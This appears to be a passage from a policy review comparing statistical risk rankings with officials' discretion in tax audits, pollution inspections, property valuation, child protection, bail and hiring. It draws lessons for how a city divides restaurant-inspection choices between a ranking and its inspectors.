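Comparing the formula's desk audits with the random ones largely avoids this problem, since inspectors couldn't tell them apart. In the 2022 version, the audits chosen by the formula were about 7 percentage points more likely to uncover evasion, a difference that could be due to chance. So the formula was probably a weak predictor of what an audit would find, even allowing for inspectors' effort.

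The inspectors may also have outperformed the formula only in the cases they proposed at the start of the year. Compared with the desk audits inspectors had planned, the formula's were 8 percentage points less likely to uncover evasion, and the ones inspectors added later were 21 points less likely. An inspector who dropped one of the formula's cases to make room for an unplanned desk audit was therefore less likely, on average, to find evasion. This comparison would be unfair to inspectors if many of the added audits were quick checks.

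### Machine learning and corruption

Bachas and colleagues simulated a better algorithm, a random forest according to the *README* for their code, to see whether it would have closed the gap. They conclude in their 2025 paper that it would have raised detected evasion only moderately, and they attribute this to inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data.

The simulation still faces the selective labels problem, because inspectors or the formula chose most of the audited firms, and relatively few were chosen at random. A random forest trained on a larger number of random audits might do better.

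The available data seem to have mattered more than the method. In full audits of firms with third-party data, the cases the formula chose were about 10 percentage points more likely to uncover evasion than those inspectors chose, but among firms without such data they were 11 points less likely to. Only around 28% of taxpayers had any third-party data, so for most firms the formula could use little beyond what the firm had declared.

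The formula did not reduce corruption either. Bachas and colleagues planned to measure corruption by asking firms about bribes, gifts and attempts at collusion, and they surveyed about 750 firms in the Dakar region, most of them soon after an audit. Such surveys can miss a good deal of corruption because firms may be reluctant to admit paying bribes.

The formula also might not have helped because inspectors in Senegal still had power over the audits themselves. Choosing firms by formula makes it harder for an owner to pay an inspector to leave the firm off the list, but the owner can still pay the inspector to find nothing or to delay the audit until the end of the year.

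### Pollution inspections in Gujarat

In India, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) compared a regulator's choices with random selection rather than with a risk score. The researchers worked with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which inspects industrial plants in the state. The board doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants, bringing it up to the required minimum. It had to assign the extra inspections at random within this group, but it still chose its usual inspections itself.

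The extra inspections accomplished little. In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that treatment plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, the plants with emissions five times the standard. The plants increased their compliance only slightly, so judging the programme by its citations would have greatly overstated its success.

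Duflo and colleagues suggest that the random inspections were poorly targeted. They estimate that when the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The regulator also reserved most of its costly penalties for extreme polluters. According to the 2014 version of their paper, the average inspection in the treatment group therefore imposed only about half as much cost on a plant as the average inspection in the control group.

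To put a value on the regulator's discretion, the researchers needed to know what would have happened without it. They built a structural model, a set of equations describing how the regulator and the plants make their decisions, and used the experiment to estimate some of its main quantities. They then simulated a regulator that carried out the same number of inspections but chose the plants at random. Discretion is worth the difference between the two:

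**value of discretion = abatement from chosen inspections − abatement from the same number of random ones**

Abatement means the reduction in pollution. The inspections that the regulator chose produced three times as much of it as random ones would have. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 chosen inspections cut pollution by 300 tonnes and 100 random ones cut it by 100. If the regulator adds 100 random inspections to its usual 100, the total rises from 300 to 400 tonnes. It has doubled the number of inspections but increased abatement by only a third, which is the kind of disappointing result the experiment produced. (The real relationship need not be this simple, because plants also respond to the inspections they expect.)

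Unlike a hit rate, this measure includes deterrence. But it depends on the model, because the experiment added random inspections to the usual ones and never included a regulator that chose all its inspections at random.

Random selection is also easy to improve on, and a regulator can do much better than chance while still missing many of the worst plants. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A risk ranking might have found more of the worst plants, but the study did not test one. Its result is evidence against replacing officials' choices with equal or random visits, but it provides little evidence on whether to replace them with a good prediction.

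### Property values in Dakar

Another experiment with Senegal's tax administration favoured the algorithm. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) studied how officials valued buildings for the property tax in Dakar, the capital. The tax depends on the rent a property earns or could earn in a year. Most rental agreements are informal and the administration had no systematic record of prices, so officials had to estimate the value on the spot.

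The experiment was part of a census that ran from June 2021 to April 2023. Knebelmann and colleagues randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, with more than 41,600 properties, into two equal groups. In one group, officials used their own judgement. In the other, officials recorded each property's characteristics, and an algorithm combined them with satellite data to predict its value. The researchers later applied a "pure rule" to the second group, using only each property's location and built area, with no information from officials.

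Certified real-estate assessors had separately valued 2,289 of the properties. The researchers treated these values as correct and measured the error of each method as

**gap = | value on the tax roll − market value |.**

The algorithm that used officials' data reduced the average error by 45% compared with officials' own estimates, and the pure rule reduced it by 56%.

The pure rule did better even though it had fitted the assessors' values less well when the researchers built it. The other algorithm used more information, but officials had entered some of it wrongly. Although they could no longer set the value directly, they still influenced it through the details they entered.

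Officials undervalued most properties, especially expensive ones. As a result, owners of the cheapest fifth of properties faced a higher effective tax rate than owners of the most expensive fifth, although the tax code implies the reverse.

| Method | Effective tax rate, cheapest fifth | Effective tax rate, most expensive fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Tax code | 4.4% | 8.6% |
| Officials' judgement | 3.8% | 1.7% |
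| Algorithm with officials' data | – | 5.2% |
| Pure rule | – | 6.6% |

Knebelmann and colleagues conclude that officials undervalued expensive properties because they did not know what those properties were worth. Corruption could also have caused this pattern, since the owner of an expensive house has the most to gain from a low valuation. But officials also undervalued expensive properties when the researchers asked them to estimate values from photographs, a task in which they had nothing to gain. In the field, the pattern was similar whether or not officials had met the owner.

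The photographs also revealed a bias. Officials valued the same property 31% lower when the researchers described the owner as retired. People in Senegal associate retirement with hardship, but retired owners in the study had neither lower incomes nor cheaper properties. So officials who lowered the value out of sympathy would often have been helping people who did not need it.

Officials did better on the cheapest properties, which they were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue. Their accuracy was also closer to the algorithm's when they had met the owner or the property was rented, perhaps because they could learn the actual rent. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that a government worried about overtaxing cheap properties should let officials value the bottom fifth and use the algorithm alone for the rest.

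The researchers used assessors' values both to build the algorithms and to judge them. This is a weakness because, if assessors make systematic mistakes, an algorithm that copies them will look accurate. The researchers tested the algorithms on properties they had not used to build them, which rules out memorisation but not shared mistakes. When they rebuilt the algorithms using values from their own surveys, the new versions were less accurate but still beat the officials.

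### Why the results differed

The three experiments differed in who made the decisions, what the rule was and how closely it was tied to the outcome that mattered.

| | Senegal tax audits | Gujarat pollution inspections | Dakar property values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | Highly skilled tax inspectors | State pollution regulator | Field officials |
| Alternative to their judgement | Formula with weights set by judgement | Random selection | Algorithm fitted to assessors' values |
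| Result of using it | 47% less evasion detected | A third as much abatement | 45–56% smaller gap |

Knebelmann and colleagues offer two explanations for the contrast between the Senegalese studies. The tax inspectors were highly skilled, and Bachas and colleagues could not observe evasion before the audits or fit their formula to it. Because the studies differed in both ways, the two explanations are hard to separate.

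The Dakar results support the idea that expertise matters. Certified assessors had more training than the field officials, and the government would have used them for every property if it could have afforded their higher pay. Knebelmann and colleagues estimate that more training, more practice or stricter selection of officials would not have improved the valuations much. Tax inspectors, by contrast, usually specialise in an industry or an area, so they see similar firms every year and learn the results of their own audits.

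Officials' skill helps mainly when it gives them private information. Tax inspectors had their clearest advantage with firms that lacked third-party data, and Dakar's officials had theirs with cheap properties, where local information was most useful. The formula did well on full audits of firms with third-party data, and the pure rule did well on expensive properties. In Senegal, then, the same officials could do better or worse than the rule depending on the case. The Gujarat regulator had poor information, but it was enough to do far better than random selection.

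The amount of data does not explain the contrast by itself. The pure rule in Dakar used only a property's location and size, which largely determine what a building would rent for. The audit formula used ten indicators over four years, but a firm's low profit margin may be a sign of evasion or of a bad year, and a firm that is evading tax has a reason to make its declarations look normal.

Fitting a rule to true outcomes clearly helped in Dakar. The researchers built the algorithms from assessors' values for 4,916 properties. These values existed whether or not an official had taken an interest in the property, which avoids the selective labels problem. It is less clear that fitting would have fixed the audit formula, since the simulated random forest offered only a moderate improvement. But the random forest was trained on a limited set of audits, so we don't know how much an algorithm could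 achieve with better records.

A tax administration can get such records by auditing some firms at random. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, use Pakistani tax returns from years when the government assigned audits entirely at random. For each taxpayer, they estimate the revenue an audit would recover immediately, its effect on the tax paid in later years, and its cost. Senegal's formula estimated none of these. It gave a high score to a firm with suspicious records even if the firm probably owed too little unpaid tax to justify an inspector's time.

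## Child-protection and bail decisions: which overrides help

In Senegal, tax inspectors most clearly outperformed the formula on firms for which it had little data. To judge whether an override helped, researchers need to know what happened afterwards, ideally from records that the official did not write. Boston's inspectors both chose the restaurants and counted the violations, but studies of child protection and bail can use hospital admissions, arrests and missed court dates.

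### A risk score for child-protection teams

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive more reports of suspected abuse and neglect than they can investigate. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a field experiment in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five staff meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports. The teams have to agree on each decision, and they choose about 30% of the reports for investigation.

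During the experiment, teams could see a risk score for some families but not for others. The score is similar to the one in Douglas County, also in Colorado. The chance of removal to foster care within two years is under 0.5% for a child who scores 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for the top score of 20. A statistical model calculates the score, mostly from the family's past contact with child protection. It does not use the new report, which the team reads before checking the score. Staff could already look up nearly all the information the model used.

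The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. The researchers randomised households and kept each one in the same group if someone reported it again. Staff did not have to look at the score, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

### Whether the score reduced harm

Grimon and Mills linked the children to hospital records from across the state. They combined six kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect into a harm index:

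**harm index = standardised average of the six counts, each first measured in standard deviations**

This gives rare events, such as an assault, as much weight as common ones. The researchers started counting 30 days after a family entered the trial, because an investigation can itself lead to medical care. The table shows the main results. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

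| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Urgent admissions per child | 0.54 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.17 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol, per child | 0.08 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the harm index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

The fall in injuries amounts to about three fewer admissions per 100 children. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the changes was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the change in the index was only just significant. The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the index or the measure of the worst 1%. They detected no change in removals to foster care or in the number of later reports.

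For 11% of the children whose scores should have been available, staff tried to see the score but could not. These children did no better than the comparison group, which supports the view that the score made the difference. The evidence that the score reduced harm is therefore fairly good, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

The evidence on inequality is weaker. Harm fell more among girls, Hispanic children, Black children and children from low-income families, but these differences could be due to chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result, which the researchers have since traced to a problem with a software command.

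### How teams chose better without following the score

Whether or not they had the score, teams investigated high-scoring children at about the same rate as low-scoring ones. Teams with the score did not investigate more children overall, or more high-scoring children, than teams without it. A manager who looked only at adherence would have concluded that the score made no difference.

Outcomes could improve even if the investigation rate at each score stays the same. In an invented example, a team can investigate 30 of 100 children, and 10 of the 100 will be badly hurt if nobody steps in. Without the score, the team picks 3 of those 10. After a better discussion, it picks 6. It still investigates 30 children, and if the three it adds have the same scores as the three it drops, the rate at each score doesn't change.

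Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved staff from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. They also point out that a high score indicates danger, not how much good another investigation would do. Within the past year, child protection had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score.

There is reasonable evidence that teams chose better. Among children they decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available, although this result is significant only at the 10% level. The two groups of families were initially alike, so the difference suggests that teams were leaving out safer children. When teams investigated, the share of children found to have an injury rose from 6% to 11%. The investigators did not normally know the score, so they are unlikely to have searched harder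 because of it.

The evidence for how the score improved these choices is weaker. Teams' notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to include words such as "new" or "prior". But the notes vary in detail, and the researchers chose which words to count. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. This fits the explanation, but Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that seeing any number simply reminded staff to think about the family's history.

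In the recordings from Douglas County, caseworkers rarely changed a decision because of a high score. The trial suggests that a similar tool can be useful even if caseworkers seldom do this.

### Whether the score alone would have done better

The trial had no group in which the county chose whom to investigate by score alone. State law requires the county to investigate some reports and forbids it to investigate others, regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores.

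The researchers had to make assumptions about children whom the team and the score would have treated differently. They assumed that a child whom the team investigated but the score would have passed over would have been just as well off without the investigation, which favours the algorithm. Even so, teams with the score did slightly better than the score alone across a realistic range of benefits from an investigation. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the paper's claim that people and the algorithm together would outperform the algorithm alone is stronger than this evidence supports.

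Children with the highest score, 20, provide a more direct test of overrides. Without the tool, children who would have scored 20 but whom teams did not investigate later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. With the tool, the figure was only 0.1, so the top-scoring children whom teams still did not investigate were in little more danger than average. Forcing teams to investigate every child who scored 20 would probably have achieved little more, though the comparison between having and not having the tool rests on a small group and its p-value is 0.070.

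### When the score was wrong

A software fault in Pennsylvania made it possible to test whether staff can recognise a bad recommendation. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a similar score in August 2016. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home was 18 or more out of 20, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that its database had been returning zeros for some of the model's inputs, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with staff's decisions. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

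Staff often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated cases with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

Staff also resisted some false alarms. The screen marked certain cases as needing a supervisor's approval to drop. Staff investigated 66% of all marked cases, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. Below the top of the score range, they investigated cases with overstated scores about as often as cases with correct ones.

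Staff took the tool into account at least some of the time. Before the launch, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have required a supervisor's approval. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of such cases.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff did well because they could still see the original records, which the fault had not changed, and had the caller's account. Staff could use these to reach their own view without noticing the fault. They had also learned the job before the county introduced the score, and newer staff might rely on it more.

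An important weakness of the study is that some recalculated scores differed from the originals because the county had updated a case, for instance by naming a different suspected abuser. If an investigation produced information that raised the recalculated score, the original score would seem too low in the cases that staff had investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these updates affected the scores less than the fault did, but the updates could still make staff look better at correcting mistakes than they were.

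### How to tell whether a bail override helped

Bail judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. By law, judges there were to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. An algorithm recommended detaining about 16% of defendants. Judges released 54% of these anyway, and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

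A judge might override the algorithm because she prefers to release more people, not because she disagrees about who is dangerous. To separate the two, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

**effect of discretion = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share**

Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants and 18% of those released commit misconduct. If she instead released the 80% with the algorithm's lowest risk scores, 14% would commit misconduct. Her discretion therefore raises the misconduct rate by 4 percentage points. A negative difference would mean she chose better than the algorithm.

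The second rate is hard to measure because of the selective labels problem: the algorithm would have released some people whom judges detained, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released. But the court assigned judges by shift, so the choice of judge was close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. If one judge had released everyone below a certain risk score, her cases would have shown the misconduct rate for that whole group.

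Few judges were that lenient, so the researchers drew a line through all the judges' release and misconduct rates and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave a misconduct rate of 14.7% for the full set of defendants. They repeated the calculation for different cut-off scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate. They did not have to extend the lines far, because judges released 83% of defendants on average.

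### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random.

The 90% estimate has a margin of error of about 12 points, so a large majority of judges clearly did worse than the algorithm. The estimate for random release is much less certain, with a margin of about 28 points. The main result changed little when the researchers relied less on extended lines or counted only violent crimes. A more sophisticated algorithm outperformed 95% of judges.

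The defendants whom judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% expected if judges had released everyone. Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct, about 15 cases per 100 defendants instead of about 13, because judges released only 83 of every 100.

Following recommendations more often does not always improve results either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before facing re-election. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual practice.

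A recommendation can also influence judges in ways that a prediction alone does not. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which bail judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a particular choice. For example, a judge who has followed a recommendation might expect less blame if the defendant commits a crime.

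### What set the better judges apart

The 10% corresponds to about six of the 62 judges, but the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them. Angelova and colleagues therefore split the judges into those who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm and the rest. The weaker group's misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, and the stronger group's was 1.5 points lower. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, so the difference was not just luck.

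The stronger judges were no more experienced than the weaker ones, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar kinds of defendants. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but the researchers tested eight characteristics, so this difference could have arisen by chance.

The stronger and weaker judges differed mainly in how they used private information. The researchers built a model of each group's decisions, using only the data available to the algorithm, and the two models performed almost identically. The stronger judges did better than the model of their own decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs, evidently because their private information made their decisions worse.

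Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so the researchers could see much of this extra information. Weaker judges were especially reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither was a good predictor of misconduct. They also gave too little weight to warnings from court staff, such as a note that the defendant was a threat to others.

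Weaker judges also seemed to overreact to alarming cases. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. Stronger judges' release rates barely changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones reported giving more weight than the weaker ones to mental health, drug problems and financial resources, and less to race.

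The stronger judges were more likely to require supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems, and less likely to demand money. If supervision and treatment reduce misconduct, part of these judges' advantage may have come from changing how defendants behaved rather than from predicting it better.

### Judges who ignored a tool

Overriding a recommendation is different from never looking at it. Only two of the 15 judges Pruss interviewed for the Pennsylvania sentencing study regularly consulted the state's risk tool, and neither could remember it ever changing a decision.

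The tool advised judges to order a background report on defendants with a low or high risk of reoffending, but judges had their own habits about when to order one and did not want to change them. Nearly half did not find the reports useful, in many counties because they could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to keep someone in jail for another eight weeks because of a computer program.

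Some judges did not know the tool existed. One called a supervising judge during the interview to check whether it was really in use. The state had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it.

Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part, and they were probably more interested in such tools than most judges, so use across the state may have been even lower. The state's analysis found that judges ordered reports at the same rate as before. The judges' disregard for the tool is little evidence of whether its advice was good, because they had not weighed it against what they knew about each defendant.

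### What carries over to inspectors

Private information is most useful when officials know what a ranking leaves out. Colorado's teams knew that the score ignored the new report that came with every case. Boston's inspectors had less information, because the docket left out restaurants with complaints and included no reasons for the restaurants it added.

The bail study also suggests that a few people can override well even when overrides do poorly on average. Boston's trial could not have identified such inspectors, because each one made only about 20 visits. Angelova and colleagues left out judges with fewer than 100 cases. At the trial's pace, an inspector would need about nine months to make 100 visits, so a city that wanted to let only its best inspectors override the rankings would need records covering at least that long.

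It would also need a fair way to compare inspectors. The bail judges saw similar defendants, but each Boston inspector works in her own wards. She also records the violations herself, whereas a bail judge doesn't influence whether the police arrest someone she released.

A judge has to decide about every defendant who comes before her, whereas an inspector picks a few places from a large pool. If a judge detains someone the algorithm recommended releasing, there is a record of the disagreement. An inspector with about 50 names and time for five visits may skip a restaurant without considering it.

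Child protection falls between the two, because staff discuss every report but can investigate only some families, so time spent on one family is not available for another. Colorado's teams improved their choices without carrying out more investigations, which is what a short-staffed inspection department would want. But they chose after discussing each case as a group, while Boston's inspectors chose from the docket on their own.

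The method used to evaluate bail judges would be hard to apply to inspectors. It works because judges released most defendants, so the researchers had to estimate outcomes only for the relatively few they detained. Boston's inspectors visited only 35% of the restaurants on their dockets, and extrapolating from 35% to 100% would be mostly guesswork.

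## Ways to divide the choice between ranking and inspector

Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm, while Senegal's tax inspectors found more evasion in the cases they chose than in those the formula chose. An agency therefore has to choose who makes the final decision based on what its own staff know and want. There are also several options between a ranking that inspectors may ignore and a schedule they must follow.

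### A model of who should decide

Athey and colleagues take Aghion and Tirole's model of authority and replace the superior's own research with an algorithm. In an inspection version of the model, a visit to the dirtiest restaurant is worth B to the agency. The inspector would rather visit another restaurant, which is worth only αB to the agency. She gets b from visiting her favourite and βb from visiting the agency's. Both α and β are at most 1, and α is close to 1 when her interests match the agency's. The algorithm identifies the dirtiest restaurant with probability E. The inspector finds out what the restaurants are like with probability e, which she can raise by working harder. If the side with the final say has no answer, it follows the other side's recommendation.

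The agency's expected payoff is one of the following:

**inspector has the final say: e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B**

**algorithm has the final say: E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B**

If e were the same in both cases, the agency would always do at least as well with the algorithm in charge. It would get the dirtiest restaurant whenever the algorithm identified it, and could use the inspector's knowledge the rest of the time. But an inspector has less reason to investigate when an algorithm may overrule her. Let e₁ be her chance of being informed when she has the final say, and e₂ her lower chance when the algorithm has it. If E is less than α, the agency should put the algorithm in charge when

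**(1 − E) / (1 − E/α) ≥ e₁ / e₂.**

The left side grows as the inspector's interests diverge from the agency's. The right side measures how much harder she works when she makes the choice. If E is at least as large as α, the algorithm should always decide.

Suppose the dirtiest restaurant has 20 violations and the algorithm identifies it half the time. Let β be 0.5, b be 0.6 and the inspector's cost of effort be e²/2. She then chooses e₁ = (1 − Eβ)b = 0.45 and e₂ = (1 − E)b = 0.3. The table shows the expected violations per visit for two inspectors, counting a visit as zero if neither side has an answer. (All these figures are invented.)

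| | Inspector has the final say | Algorithm has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Her favourite restaurant has 16 violations (α = 0.8) | 12.7 | 12.4 |
| Her favourite restaurant has 12 violations (α = 0.6) | 10.9 | 11.8 |

The agency should let the first inspector decide and overrule the second. The two arrangements are equally good when the favourite has 15 violations.

An algorithm's mistakes strengthen the case for letting the inspector decide. Suppose that in a fifth of the cases where the algorithm gives an answer, it picks a restaurant with only 5 violations, which is worth 0.25b to the inspector. The first inspector's yield then falls to 10.9 if the algorithm decides, but only to about 12.0 if she does.

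A more reliable algorithm can also make an organisation worse off, because people may stop gathering their own information. If b were 1 instead of 0.6, the first inspector would always be informed when working without an algorithm, and would find 16 violations per visit. With the original algorithm, she would find 14.5 if she decided and 14 if the algorithm did. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes do better with a less reliable algorithm than it could build, or even with one whose recommendations its staff dislike. An agency would need good evidence that its inspectors respond this strongly before deliberately weakening a ranking. Boston's trial did not measure how much inspectors found out before choosing.

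Boston's results also aren't enough to determine α, because inspectors may have had goals other than finding violations, or may have wanted to find violations but not known where to look. Better incentives would help with the first problem and better information with the second.

### When private information justifies delegation

*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models a yes-or-no decision in which the organisation and the official both see the algorithm's prediction, but only the official sees some further evidence. The organisation gains from delegating the decision to her only if her evidence could change the choice and the organisation would make the same choice as her after seeing it.

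Suppose an agency wants to inspect any restaurant with at least a 30% chance of a serious violation, while the inspector thinks a visit is worthwhile only if the chance is at least 50%. The algorithm estimates the chance at 40% for one restaurant. If the inspector's own evidence will move that estimate to either 20% or 60%, the agency should let her decide, because both would skip the restaurant at 20% and visit it at 60%. If her evidence will move it only to 35% or 45%, the agency should order the visit, because she would skip the restaurant either way and both figures are above the agency's threshold.

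Better evidence can make an inspector's decisions worse for her agency. If the algorithm puts a restaurant's risk at 60% and her evidence can move this only to 55% or 65%, she will visit either way. If stronger evidence can move it to 45% or 75%, she will skip the restaurant at 45%, although the agency would still want it inspected.

In this model, whether the ranking or the inspector should decide depends on the case. When the predicted risk is very high, the inspector is unlikely to know anything that would justify skipping the visit, so an agency could require visits to the places at the top of the ranking and let her decide about the less certain ones. The model does not fit inspections perfectly, because an inspector chooses a few places from many and each visit takes time she could spend elsewhere.

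### Exceptions with written reasons

The simplest arrangement is to keep the ranking advisory, which can be worthwhile even if officials follow only part of it. Ludwig and colleagues estimated that giving New York City's bail judges an algorithm's advice would save about $34.5 million a year, from roughly 1,000 fewer detentions, assuming the judges achieved only a quarter of the possible reduction in detention. The savings depend on that assumption, and an agency whose staff ignore its ranking completely would save nothing.

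A stricter option is to have inspectors follow the ranking unless they record a reason for departing from it. In GovTech's *Analytics with a Side of Discretion*, Stephen Goldsmith, a Harvard professor and former mayor of Indianapolis, recommends "documented exceptions" for health inspectors. When an inspector finds that a rule does not fit the situation, she departs from it and records the decision and what she did instead. Goldsmith wants to give inspectors more freedom from rigid checklists and does not propose a fixed order of visits, but an agency could apply the same idea to a ranking.

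Requiring inspectors to give a reason for overriding the ranking should discourage overrides based on a vague hunch, while an inspector who knows a restaurant has closed can say so in a few words. The agency would also learn from these reasons what its data are missing.

This method adds paperwork, and it depends on someone reading the reasons inspectors give. Inspectors will soon learn a phrase that works if supervisors accept any reason, and they may waste visits on places they know are closed if supervisors reject too many.

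Goldsmith reports no test of the idea. The nearest evidence comes from Allegheny County, where child-protection staff investigated more high-scoring cases once they needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. But the county introduced the score and the approval rule together, so the rule may not have caused the increase.

### Reserving visits for the ranking

An agency can set aside a fixed share of visits for places the ranking recommends and let inspectors choose the rest, as in EPA's hazardous-waste field test. If Boston had reserved half of the 280 visits for restaurants that an algorithm ranked highly and left the other half to the inspectors' own lists, the average would have been

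0.5 × 13.0 + 0.5 × 7.9 = 10.5

weighted violations, compared with the actual 9.2. That would have meant about 350 more over the trial, assuming that the restaurants inspectors skipped were as dirty as similar ones they visited.

Splitting visits between those based on the ranking and those chosen by inspectors gives up part of the possible gain but limits the damage if either method works badly. It also lets the agency compare the two methods, as long as the same inspectors make both kinds of visit and don't know which is which. The agency can change the shares as results come in.

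However, the agency has to protect the reserved visits, or inspectors may put them aside in favor of cases they chose themselves, as Senegal's tax inspectors did. It could prevent this by counting completed visits each month instead of planned ones.

### Limiting the number of overrides

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), which Glaeser and colleagues compared with Boston, provides the closest evidence on whether to limit overrides. It studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from best to worst, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The firms mainly wanted workers who would stay, because half of those who left did so within about 99 days, after several weeks of paid training.

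The test helped. Firms introduced it at different times in different places, and workers hired with it stayed about 25% longer. The researchers then examined how often each of 445 managers hired against its advice. They defined a manager's exception rate in each pool of applicants as

**exception rate = number of times a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one ÷ largest number possible in that pool**

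Suppose four green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. She has chosen a yellow applicant over three greens, which counts as three exceptions. The most she could have made is eight, by hiring both yellows over all four greens, so her exception rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

Managers with higher exception rates hired people who left sooner. Stays were about 6% shorter for each one-standard-deviation increase in the rate, even among managers in the same location with similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, their hires should have stayed longer.

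Hoffman and colleagues checked whether managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster. They had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers and found no sign that exceptions raised it.

The researchers could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been yellow applicants hired after green ones had turned the job down. The result held when they used only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where such hires were less likely. They also compared workers hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants whom the same manager passed over and hired in a later month. Greens who had waited stayed 14% longer than reds hired ahead of them, but only 4% longer than yellows, and the 4% difference was uncertain.

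Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms could limit exceptions, particularly for managers who make many, but no firm in the study tested a limit. They warn that limits could demoralise managers and would hurt those with useful private information.

A cap restricts good and bad overrides alike. In the earlier example of the refitted kitchens, an inspector with good reasons for her 20 overrides finds 13 violations per visit, and a colleague acting on a hunch finds 11. If the city allows only 10 overrides each, her average falls to 12.5 and his rises to 11.5. The cap helps the city only if it has more inspectors like him than like her, or if bad overrides miss more violations than good ones add.

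Frankel (2021), in *Selecting Applicants*, offers a more flexible limit. Under some conditions, the best contract lets a manager accept any group of applicants whose average test score is high enough. A city could similarly let an inspector choose any five restaurants with an average of at least 11 predicted violations. She could visit one with a prediction of 5 if the other four had predictions of 14, 13, 12 and 11.

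With this limit, larger departures from the ranking use up more of an inspector's freedom, whereas under a cap, all departures count the same. The city would have to set a separate minimum for each ward, since some have fewer high-risk restaurants. Frankel's result is theoretical and concerns hiring.

### Judging each inspector's overrides by their results

A limit could also depend on the inspector's record, since a minority of the bail judges did better than the algorithm.

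*Discretion in the Loop* describes a test of whether officials use information that an algorithm lacks. The researchers applied it to advisers at Georgia State University, who recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave in 5,269 meetings with students. The test compares students who look alike in the data available to an algorithm. If advisers relied only on those data and their help had no effect, students who received a given kind of help should later do no better or worse than similar students who did not. Results differed for five kinds of help, which made up about two thirds of all the help given.

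This result is consistent with expertise but does not prove it, because the help may have changed how students did. Inspections are simpler because choosing to visit a restaurant does not usually change what the inspector finds there that day. An agency could compare the places an inspector chose with the recommended ones she skipped, if someone inspected a random sample of the skipped ones.

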